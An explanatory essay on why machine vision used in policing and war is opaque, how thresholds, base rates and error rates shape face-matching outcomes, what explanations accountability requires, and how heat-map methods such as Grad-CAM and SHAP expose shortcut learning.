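# Can opaque machine vision be made legible to the people it affects?

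## What is opaque about machine vision, and to whom?

Machine vision is software that classifies, locates or matches things in images. Police forces use it to search custody photographs for a face from a security camera. Border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passports, and armed forces use it to find vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite footage, as the US military has done since 2017 under the name Project Maven. Rettberg (2023), in *Machine Vision*, defines the term more broadly, as any registration, analysis and representation of visual information by machines, so that its history can start with mirrors and telescopes. Most of the systems that now single people out use neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training rather than from rules written by a programmer.

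Machine vision systems are opaque in that people often cannot find out how or why a system produced its output. Both the analyst at the screen and the person whose door the police knock on have this problem, but they lack different things. Engineers have developed methods for visualising or explaining what a network computes. Whether those methods help anyone hold the users of machine vision to account depends first on what is hidden. Some of what people call a black box is simple arithmetic, and some of the obscurity has nothing to do with the network.

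### From pixels to an alert

When a drone camera films a lorry on a road, the computer stores each frame as a grid of pixels. Each pixel is three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so a frame of 640 by 640 pixels is about 1.2 million numbers. An object detector takes in those numbers and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score.

The first operation is a filter, a small grid of numbers (the "weights") that the program slides across the frame. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the results. Suppose the frame is in shades of grey and a three-by-three filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over plain road, where every pixel has the value 10, the sum is 0. At the edge of the lorry, where the left column covers pixels of 10 and the right column covers pixels of 200, the sum is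 570. The sums from the whole frame form a new grid, called a feature map, with large numbers wherever there is a vertical edge like this one.

A real detector has dozens of filters in its first layer. Each later layer applies more filters to the feature maps of the layer before it. Between layers, the program typically sets negative sums to zero, because without a step like this all the layers would reduce to a single one. Several layers in, one number in a map can depend on a large part of the frame and on a mixture of edges, colours and textures that nobody specified. These intermediate numbers are the network's internal features.

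The weights in the example above were picked by hand, but in practice they start out random and a training program adjusts them, using images that people supply with the correct labels. Rettberg describes a network that gives a photograph of a cat a score of 0.6 when the correct value is 1. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase or decrease would have brought the score nearer to 1, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this for a very large number of images.

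The last layers turn features into proposals. For many positions in the frame they produce four numbers that fix the corners of a box, and a raw score for each possible label. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−z), squeezes the raw score z into the range from 0 to 1, so that a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. The program then discards any box that largely overlaps a higher-scoring box with the same label, which leaves one box for one lorry. Finally it compares the remaining scores with a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the lorry appears on the analyst's screen in a coloured box marked "truck, 88%". With the threshold at 0.9, the analyst gets no alert. (Newer detectors often use a different kind of layer, the transformer, and some skip the discarding step. They too go from pixel values through learned weights to scored boxes.)

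The 88% is a confidence score, which is easy to mistake for the chance that the label is right. Training raises the score for correct labels and lowers it for wrong ones, but the score need not equal that chance. Suppose a team collects a thousand boxes labelled as trucks with scores near 0.88, checks them on the ground and finds 600 trucks. The chance of being right was then 60%. The analyst can't see this gap on the screen. Finding it requires a comparison with known cases, and a comparison made over desert may not hold for a city in winter.

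### From a face to a ranked list

A face matcher uses much of the same technology, but it can't rely on a fixed set of labels because it has to handle people who weren't in its training images. The program finds the face, locates the eyes, crops and straightens the picture, and passes it through a network that outputs a vector, here a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training moves the vectors of two photographs of the same person closer together and the vectors of different people further apart. No single number in the list has to represent the width of a nose or any other feature we have a name for.

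To compare two faces, the program computes a similarity score from their vectors. A common method is to scale each vector to length 1, multiply the two vectors number by number and add the products. With simplified vectors of three numbers, a face from a security camera might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its score is 0.96 against a stored face (0.8, 0.6, 0) and 0.48 against another stored face (0, 0.6, 0.8). The program scores every face in the database this way and sorts them, and the highest-scoring faces become the candidate list that an officer looks through.

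In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. A search has two settings, the number of top matches to return and the minimum similarity a stored face needs to be included. The laboratory first turned off the similarity minimum and ran 3,513 searches with photographs of volunteers whose faces were among roughly 180,000 in a test database. The correct person was the top match in 3,510 searches.

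That is nearly perfect, but it covers only searches where the right person was in the database. With no threshold, a matcher returns its closest candidates for any face, so if the person is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, including the one ranked first. The score alone does not show whether a candidate is the right person. The laboratory notes that scores depend on the algorithm and that thresholds for different products are not directly comparable, so 0.8 is a position on this product's own scale, not an 80% chance of a match.

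### What the threshold decides

The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches with faces that were not in the database and counted how many returned a candidate at various thresholds. At 0.90 none did, but the matcher also missed 8.1% of the people who were in the database. At 0.70 it missed only 0.2% of them, but returned a false candidate in 32.6% of the 3,914 searches.

The table applies these rates to an imaginary caseload of 100,000 police searches, in 1,000 of which the person pictured is in the database. It counts each search that returns anyone as one alert, and ignores wrong faces that appear alongside the right one.

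| Threshold | People found | People missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 81 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 974 | 26 | 198 | 83% |
| 0.80 | 990 | 10 | 2,673 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 995 | 5 | 12,969 | 7% |
| 0.70 | 998 | 2 | 32,274 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 16 more people and adds 2,475 false alerts. Whether that is worthwhile is a policy question that can't be settled by examining the network, because it depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged.

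The last column also depends on how often the person being searched for is in the database, which is a fact about the searches and not the software. The share of alerts that are right is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of searches where the person is in the database, *t* is the rate at which the matcher finds such people, and *f* is its false-alert rate. At the 0.80 threshold, *t* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.027. With the same model and threshold, 97% of alerts are right if half of all searches have a true match, 27% if one in a hundred does, as in the table, and about 3.5% if one in a thousand does. Statisticians call *p* the base rate, and a low one can make most alerts false even when the detector is good. The same problem arises when analysts search a whole province for a handful of missile launchers.

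Live facial recognition can also be opaque to the police who use it. In a trial on London's railways, police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, as Liang reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). An officer can't judge from that tiny error rate alone how far to trust an alert, because that also depends on how many wanted people walked past the cameras.

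The laboratory's figures are more useful for showing patterns of error than for predicting error rates in real use. Zero false alerts in 3,914 searches is still compatible with a true rate of around one in 1,300, and the evidence is weaker than the number of searches suggests because they reused photographs of the same 401 volunteers. The photographs were mostly of good quality. The real database holds more than 19 million custody photos, about a hundred times as many as the test database, and each extra face adds another chance of a lookalike. The averages also hide large differences between groups. At the 0.80 threshold, searches with a photograph of a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false candidate 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for Black men.

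The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and the National Police Chiefs' Council both refused to tell the reporters Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police currently use. Their investigation, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, published in December 2025, found that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of too few leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

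### Four sources of opacity

That refusal is an ordinary kind of opacity. The threshold is a single number, and a reader could work out roughly what it implies from the table above. In her 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished this kind of deliberate secrecy by a company or state from two other forms of opacity. An organisation may keep secrets to protect a product from competitors, to stop people from gaming the system or to avoid embarrassment. Disclosure would end this form of opacity, whatever the motive.

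Burrell's second source of opacity is lack of technical knowledge. Reading code or a table of error rates is a specialist skill. If the Home Office announced that the threshold was 0.80, many people in the database would probably misread it to mean that the police act only on matches that are 80% certain. Better education would help, and so would access to an expert on their side.

The third source of opacity, the scale and form of the learned model, remains even for an expert with full access. Burrell's example was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its internal units did not correspond to the bars and loops a person would use to describe a 4 or an 8.

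Anyone can check what the edge filter described earlier does and say why it gave 570. A mid-sized detector, by contrast, stores no short explanation of why it gave a score or why a weight has its value. It has something like 25 million weights, and a person reading one per second without sleeping would need more than nine months to get through them. A developer could print every multiplication behind the lorry's score of 0.88, but even a complete and exact printout would not contain a reason such as "because it has a flat bed and six wheels". That reason refers to features that have names, and training adjusted the weights to produce correct labels without requiring the features along the way to match anything with a name. Training also kept no record of which images were responsible for which weight. Each weight is the sum of a huge number of small adjustments, and the same images in a different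 order would usually have produced different weights, quite possibly with much the same accuracy.

The feature maps inside a detector are pictures of a kind, though people don't ordinarily look at them. The German filmmaker Harun Farocki coined the term "operational images" for pictures that machines make to act on, rather than for people to look at. In a 2003 lecture, published in Portuguese translation as *Imagens fantasmas* (2015), he developed the idea from footage shot by cameras on bombs. *Operative Images* (Hoel, 2018) quotes him in English as saying that such images "do not represent an object, but rather are part of an operation". *The Labor of Authorship*, an essay on Farocki's early writing, recounts that he took the idea from the French critic Roland Barthes. For Barthes, a woodcutter who uses the word "tree" while working is not talking about the tree, because the word is part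 of the job of felling it.

The artist Trevor Paglen later concluded, in a 2014 essay in e-flux, that operational images were increasingly invisible to people. Anthony Downey, writing in Eurozine in 2024, argues that as numeric code for targeting they are not even images. Paglen also noticed the irony that the pictures in Farocki's own video installations were versions that machines had already prepared for human viewing. Harun Farocki Institut's *Which Operativity?* takes up this point. The analyst's screen likewise shows a version made for people, a video with a coloured box on it, but the detector computed the box from feature maps that never appear there. An analyst can compare the box with the video to judge whether it contains a lorry, but can't tell from that comparison what in the frame drove the score.

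The organisation around the model is a fourth source of opacity, in addition to Burrell's three. Somebody chooses the training images and somebody else labels them, often an underpaid crowdworker, according to an article in the magazine Logic. A company trains the model, a ministry buys it and police chiefs set the threshold. Even a single search can involve manual work that changes the result. The tested matcher lets an operator mark the position of the eyes by hand and run the search again, and the National Physical Laboratory did so for 28 photographs where the first outcome looked odd. According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, a trained user and an investigating officer must then both visually assess every potential match. Each of these people may understand their own part well, but there may still be nobody who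 can explain the whole process, and a perfect explanation of the network would not explain it either.

### Who is in the dark about what

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes asking to whom a system is interpretable, not just whether it is. It distinguishes the people who create a system, operate it, make decisions with it, examine it, are subject to its decisions, or have their data in it. One of its scenarios is a military operation to kill or capture someone, in which analysts are the operators, a mission commander gives the order, and a tribunal examines it afterwards. The table below applies this approach to machine vision in policing and war. It describes typical positions, and a particular case may be better or worse.

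| | Usually has | Is in the dark about | Main sources of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the training images, test results | Why the features came out as they did; how the model performs in the field; what users do with its output | Scale and form; organisation |
| Operator | The image, the box or candidate list, the score | What in the image produced the score; how often such scores are right; what fell below the threshold | Scale and form; technical knowledge |
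| Commander | A summary or recommendation from the operator | How much of it rests on a model; the error rate for this kind of target; how carefully anyone checked | Organisation; technical knowledge |
| Investigator | Whatever the organisation hands over afterwards | Which model version and threshold were in use; what the operator saw; faults that others already knew about | Secrecy; organisation |
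| Affected person | The consequence: a stop, an arrest, a strike | Whether software played any part, and so everything else in this column | All four |

Even an official investigator with legal powers can be in a weak position. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police about facial recognition. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said that the office had learned of the bias in the police matcher only the week before. Police chiefs had known for about fourteen months. Keaney called it "disappointing". The regulator could have learned of the problem without a better view into the neural network if someone had sent it the test results.

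The affected person is worse off, and in a retrospective search may never have been in front of the camera. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match directly affects someone whose photograph was already in the database and who now appears on a candidate list, rather than the unknown person in the police's picture. The person listed has no reason to suspect that a search took place, and so no reason to ask about thresholds or scores.

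War adds another obstacle, because an enemy would want the same information as an affected person. Tomsett and colleagues observe that the enemy in their military scenario may want an explanation to avoid being detected and shot. They define the person subject to the decision as "the target, or agent identified as the target", which covers both the real target and anyone the system mistakes for one. Before the strike, the commander may have no way to tell which of the two the system has detected. An armed force that hides its detector's workings from its enemies therefore also hides them from the people it misidentifies.

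## What would an explanation have to show for someone to be held to account?

If an armed force published every detail of its detector, the people the detector had misidentified would know more, but nobody would yet have to answer for the mistake. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, a professor of public administration, was writing about the European Union, but the definition also suits a police force or an army. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist.

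If one part is missing, the others may achieve little. The reporters who asked for the police's face-matching threshold could publish a story about the refusal, but they couldn't make the Home Office answer. The Information Commissioner's Office has legal powers, but it couldn't ask about a bias it hadn't been told about. Bovens also insists that the actor must at least risk consequences, because otherwise the actor is only handing out information. The consequences can be indirect. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but their reports can lead a parliament to put pressure on a minister.

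Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability. Openness helps give forums the information they need, but a published document may have no reader whose job is to examine it. Software can't be accountable, since it has no duties and nothing to lose. An explanation of a network's output can only be evidence in an account that a person or organisation gives.

### One wrong match

Suppose a shop camera records a shoplifter's face, and police arrest a bus driver who has an old custody photograph in the database. He was driving his route at the time of the theft. The police use the simplified matcher from the previous section, which represents each face with three numbers. The camera picture gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the driver's photograph gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the force's threshold is 0.90.

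These are the two faces that scored 0.96 earlier, so the matcher returned the driver. Anyone can check the sum. Suppose an expert could also say exactly how each picture produced its three numbers, which nobody can do for a real network. The driver would then have a complete explanation of what caused the output.

He still doesn't know whether a score of 0.96 was a good reason to arrest him. To justify the arrest, the police would have to say how often such matches are right in searches like this one, what other evidence they had, and why it was enough. In the caseload imagined earlier, only 27% of alerts were right with the real matcher's threshold at 0.80. Officers who arrested people on those alerts alone would usually arrest the wrong person, even if an engineer could explain each score precisely.

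The driver also doesn't know who chose the threshold, who ran the search, who compared the two pictures by eye, or who authorised the arrest. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member, or each individual for their own part. A court might order the force to compensate the driver without finding out which officer went wrong, but a disciplinary panel needs to know. Bovens considers individual accountability by far the fairest basis for punishment, but it also needs the most detailed record of who did what.

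Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, similarly separates cause from responsibility. Dykstra works at RTX BBN Technologies, a research company owned by a defence contractor, and writes about software agents in computer security. An organisation may have documented and tested such an agent and reconstructed the cause of a failure, but still have nobody who can say who was responsible for the decision, what evidence supported it, or how anyone could have challenged it before the harm occurred.

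### Five tests for an explanation

A forum that receives a false account will judge something that didn't happen. If the account is true but covers only the network, the forum may never reach the person who set the threshold or approved the arrest. The forum can't question an account it doesn't understand, and its judgement may not help the driver if it comes after he has lost his job. These failures suggest five tests.

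1. Is the explanation faithful? It has to reflect what caused the output. One check is to change whatever the explanation names and see whether the output changes too. If an explanation credits the driver's eyebrows, covering them in the photograph should lower the score.
2. Does it cover the whole decision? It has to run from the choice of model and threshold to the arrest or strike, and include the justification for acting and the people responsible.
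3. Can its recipient understand it? Asking people whether they find it clear is a weak check. A better one is whether they can use it, for instance to pick out the matches that are wrong.
4. Does it arrive in time? It has to come while the recipient can still do something with it.
5. Does it give grounds to contest the decision? It has to name something that might be wrong and that the recipient can check, or ask someone else to check. "The system scored you 0.96" fails. "We had no evidence except the match" passes.

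It is hard to do well on all five at once. A printout of every multiplication is faithful, but the driver can't read it. Many explanation methods fit a simple model that imitates the real one for inputs close to the case in question. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that designers of such a model must trade off how well it imitates the original, how easy it is to understand, and the range of inputs it holds for.

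The tests also give different results for different people. Bovens describes a problem of many eyes, in which each forum wants different information and applies its own standards. People who aren't forums, such as the engineer and the operator, also want different information and apply their own standards.

| Recipient | Uses the explanation to | What it should contain | When it stops being useful |
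|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and fix a fault | What in the image and the training data led to the error | When the faulty model is already in use |
| Operator | Accept or reject one output | Signs that this particular output may be wrong | When the operator has passed the alert on |
| Commander | Decide whether to act | How much rests on the model, its error rate for this kind of target, and any other evidence | When the order has gone out |
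| Investigator | Establish what happened and who was responsible | The model version, the threshold, and what each person saw and did | When records have disappeared or legal time limits have passed |
| Affected person | Challenge the decision or seek redress | That software played a part, what else the decision rested on, and where to complain | When the harm is done, or the deadline to complain has passed |

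An explanation on the operator's screen may prevent a mistake, but it doesn't by itself hold anyone to account. It can matter later, because an operator who ignored a clear warning bears more responsibility than one who saw only a score. Any explanation comes too late for someone killed in a strike, so the fourth test has to apply to whoever could have stopped the strike, and afterwards to the survivors.

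### How much of the model has to be open?

In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on the harm weapons cause, argues that people must be able to understand how a weapon works. If users can't understand a system, it reasons, they will struggle to predict what it will do, and others will struggle to hold them to account for the outcome. Civilian law and policy already impose some duties to explain automated decisions, and in war the outcomes include severe harm. A legal requirement of explicability would prohibit some kinds of system and give the officials who review new weapons a basis for examining the rest. The best thing about this proposal is that the rule would apply before anyone uses the weapon, so a commander could not excuse a strike afterwards by saying that nobody could have known how the detector would behave.

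It is sometimes possible to predict how often a detector will make mistakes without seeing its inner workings. Suppose tests over desert show that it mistakes one bus in 200 for a missile launcher. A commander can use that figure to decide whether to rely on the detector there, and a tribunal can use it to judge the decision, without either knowing why the mistakes occur. The figure is less useful over a city in winter, because nobody can tell whether snow or narrow streets will change the error rate without knowing which features the detector relies on. So Article 36's argument is strongest where conditions differ from those in the tests, as they often will in war.

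Wachter and colleagues think that people affected by a decision often don't need to know the system's inner workings. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result next time. They propose counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the output to be different. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have agreed at £45,000. She can check whether the £30,000 is correct without knowing the model's weights.

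To find a counterfactual, a program starts with the person's data *x* and the output they would have preferred, *y′*. It then searches for altered data *x′* that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f* is the model, with its weights held fixed. The first term is large while the output is far from *y′*, and the second grows as *x′* moves away from the real person's data. The program raises λ, which sets how much the first term counts, until the output is close enough to *y′*. To measure the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to leave most variables unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

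The choice of distance measure can change a counterfactual explanation a lot. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would give one Black student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the student would have to be white and have an earlier grade average of 5.3, far outside the normal range, instead of 3.3. With the distance they recommend, the student would have to be white and have an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28. Both answers show that race affected the prediction, which would give the student good grounds to complain. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

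The variables in a picture are its pixels, and the smallest change to them that alters the output is often a pattern that people can barely see. Researchers call these patterns adversarial perturbations and use them to fool image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that counterfactuals for natural images would need more research before anyone could rely on them as explanations.

More realistic pictures would not necessarily help the bus driver. His score would have been 0.89, just below the threshold, if his photograph had given the vector (0.90, 0.44, 0). That counterfactual is correct, but he can't change his face and his data contain no error to correct. Counterfactuals about the choices people made around the model would be more useful to him, such as "if we had set the threshold at 0.97, you would not have been on the list" or "if an officer had checked your shift, we would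 not have arrested you".

The driver may also suspect that the police broke their own rules to single him out. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to settle such doubts. In machine learning, the code shows how the training worked but not the rule it produced. Even if the police disclosed the rule, the driver couldn't be sure that they had used it on him, and disclosure might help other people evade the system. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to build systems that can prove "procedural regularity", meaning that the same announced rules applied in every case.

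One of their tools is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before running any searches, the police combine their threshold with a long random number and run both through a function that produces a short fingerprint. They publish the fingerprint, which nobody can feasibly use to work out the threshold. If a judge later asks, the police hand over both numbers, and the judge's expert recomputes the fingerprint, which a different threshold would not reproduce. The expert can then repeat the search with the committed threshold and see whether the driver still appears. The police could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the result followed from the committed threshold without revealing the threshold even to the judge. If British police had published a new commitment with every change, outsiders would have known in 2024 that the police had raised their threshold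 and then lowered it again.

As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, this would catch a police force that bends its rules, but not one whose rules are bad. A force that used the same threshold for everyone would pass a check of procedural regularity, even though the police matcher returns false candidates far more often for Black women than for white women. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools can't guarantee the absence of bias, because bias often originates in society rather than in the code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* objects on democratic grounds, arguing that communities affected by criminal law enforcement want a say in the policy and that a vendor's assurance of fairness doesn't give them one.

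Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), doubt that looking inside a system would ever be enough to hold someone to account. They describe ten limits of transparency. One is that disclosure may change nothing if no institution is able and willing to act on what it learns. Another is that it leaves individuals with the burden of finding and interpreting the information. An organisation can also hide something by releasing so much material that nobody finds it. Ananny and Crawford would rather look across a system, at how its people, institutions, data and code work together.

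Looking across the whole system suits the driver's case, where the worst mistake was to arrest someone on a match alone. But it can make the problem of many hands worse, because a forum still has to decide whom to question when a network of people and machines produced the arrest. Studying the parts separately also helps. The National Physical Laboratory measured the gap between Black and white women by testing the matcher apart from the officers who use it, without needing to read its weights.

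### Aren't people opaque too?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that many critics of opaque software apply a double standard. Nobody can inspect the processes in a judge's brain, and people are often wrong about why they did something, yet we usually accept a few sentences of reasons from them. Regulators who insist on seeing inside a model may reject an accurate system for failing a test that no judge could pass.

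Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their reasons. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. An officer who says that the driver and the shoplifter have the same jaw may be just as wrong about their own reasons. In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the researchers attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

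In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Someone can accept the first premise and still reject the second, because accountability depends on more than access to the causes of a decision. A court can question the officer who approved the match, compare their answers with the evidence, and punish them for lying. Dykstra makes this point about delegating work to software. A colleague who signs off on a change can testify and has professional duties, whereas a software agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be. People can also say that they don't know, while a matcher without a threshold returns a face for every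 search.

The reasons people give can also shape what they do next, even when those reasons are wrong about what they did before. In follow-up experiments, volunteers who saw the same two faces again tended to choose the one they had been tricked into defending. If an officer tells a court that a score above 0.95 is enough for an arrest, the court can ask why the officer ignored a score of 0.97 in another case. An explanation that a second program produces for one search does not constrain the next search in this way.

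In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for people in two kinds of situation. Scale seems a good reason for a higher standard in policing, because a fault in a face matcher can recur in every force that uses it, while an officer who is bad at recognising faces affects their own cases.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that a court rarely needs to know how a model works internally to judge an arrest. It needs the kind of reasons people ordinarily use to justify what they do, and evidence that those reasons are true. Their argument also counts against the idea that adding a human check makes a decision transparent, since an officer's comparison of two faces is opaque too. The officer adds accountability only if someone with the power to question them does so. If "the computer matched him" is enough to end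 the questioning, the person arrested is no better off than if the software had ordered the arrest.

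## Do heat maps show what a vision model responded to?

The usual way to explain a single output of a vision model is with a heat map, which colours the regions of the image said to have mattered. For the bus driver's false match, it might be his custody photograph with red over the eyes and blue over the chin. An engineer produces the colours by applying a second method to the finished model, so they can misrepresent what the model responded to. Their reliability depends on the method, and the common methods work quite differently.

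### Gradients

Making one pixel in the picture of the lorry slightly brighter will change the score for "truck" a little. The change in the score per unit of brightness is that pixel's gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and carrying the same calculation back to the pixels gives the gradient of every pixel in one pass. The simplest heat map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

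A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. For example, a windscreen pixel might add 0.01 to the raw score for each unit of brightness up to 100, and nothing beyond that. At a brightness of 200 its gradient is zero, so the map leaves it blank, even though making the pixel black would lower the score by one point.

Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a baseline picture, often a black one, and fading in the real picture. The method averages each pixel's gradient over the whole fade, then multiplies the average by how much the pixel changed:

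IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

*x* is the picture, *b* is the baseline, *S* is the score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real picture. The windscreen pixel has a gradient of 0.01 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second half, so its average gradient is 0.005 and its full contribution is 0.005 × 200 = 1. The contributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's.

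The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the real picture gets a score of exactly zero, because *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is zero. If a detector recognised lorries by their black tyres, the map would show almost nothing on the tyres.

### Grad-CAM by hand

Maps made from pixel gradients tend to be speckled and hard to read. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked instead with the feature maps of a network's last filter layer, where one number can stand for something as large as a wheel. For each feature map *A*ₖ, the program computes the gradient of the label's raw score *y* with respect to every cell, and averages these gradients over the map's *Z* cells to get a weight:

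*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets every negative cell to zero:

*L* = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ)

Take a network with two feature maps of two rows and two columns. The first responds to a flat cargo bed at the top left and is [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. The second responds to a row of passenger windows at the bottom right and is [[0, 0], [0, 4]]. For the label "truck", the cargo bed has a weight of 0.5 and the windows have a weight of −0.25, since windows suggest a bus. The weighted sum is:

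0.5 × [[2, 0], [0, 0]] − 0.25 × [[0, 0], [0, 4]] = [[1, 0], [0, −1]]

The last step turns the −1 into 0 and leaves [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. An analyst would see red over the cargo bed and nothing over the windows, although the windows counted against "truck" as strongly as the bed counted for it.

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative cells because they wanted to show where an object is, and negative cells are likely to belong to other objects. That is reasonable for finding a cat in a photograph, but an operator deciding whether to accept an alert also needs to see the evidence against it. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradients, which here would give [[0, 0], [0, 1]] and colour the windows. If the evidence against a label outweighs the evidence for it in every cell, ordinary Grad-CAM produces an empty picture, which *Understanding Character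 Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) reports for some of its samples.

The maps are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer had 14 by 14 cells, so the program had to stretch 196 numbers over the whole picture. But the method is flexible, because the score *y* can be any output that the program can compute gradients for, which would include the similarity between two faces.

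### Covering parts of the picture

LIME and SHAP, two other popular methods, can work without gradients. LIME makes many copies of a picture with different patches hidden, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula that predicts the model's score based on which patches are visible. The formula has one coefficient for each patch, which determines that patch's colour in the heat map.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose a detector gives these scores for "truck":

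| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Cargo bed only | 0.5 |
| Wheels only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Uncovering the cargo bed adds 0.4 if the wheels are still hidden and 0.6 if they are already visible, so SHAP gives the bed the average, 0.5. The wheels get 0.3 by the same rule. Together they add up to 0.8, the difference between the score for the whole image and the score with everything hidden. Twenty patches can be hidden or shown in more than a million combinations, so in practice the program tries a sample.

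Neither method needs the model's weights, so a court's expert could use them on a face matcher whose vendor keeps the weights secret, as long as the expert can run the matcher on altered pictures.

### The horse and the source tag

Heat maps have exposed mistakes that accuracy tests missed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On horses, a neural network had an average precision of 81.6% and an older type of classifier had 80.5%, so the difference in how they worked wasn't visible in the test results. The researchers made heat maps with their own method, which divides the classifier's score backwards through the model until every pixel has a share. The maps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for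 the older classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag.

The researchers then edited the tag out of a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade of using the collection. Researchers call this kind of error a shortcut, or a Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the original Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was relying on the questioners' faces.

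Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that their models could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way, taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. The networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half their performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers that label the body's left or right side, which differed in style between the two collections.

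To check, the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and swapping markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Tests at new hospitals would not have caught every such shortcut. For example, the second set of hospitals had similar differences in how patients were positioned, so a network that relied on them would still have looked accurate there.

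A heat map can also help repair a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

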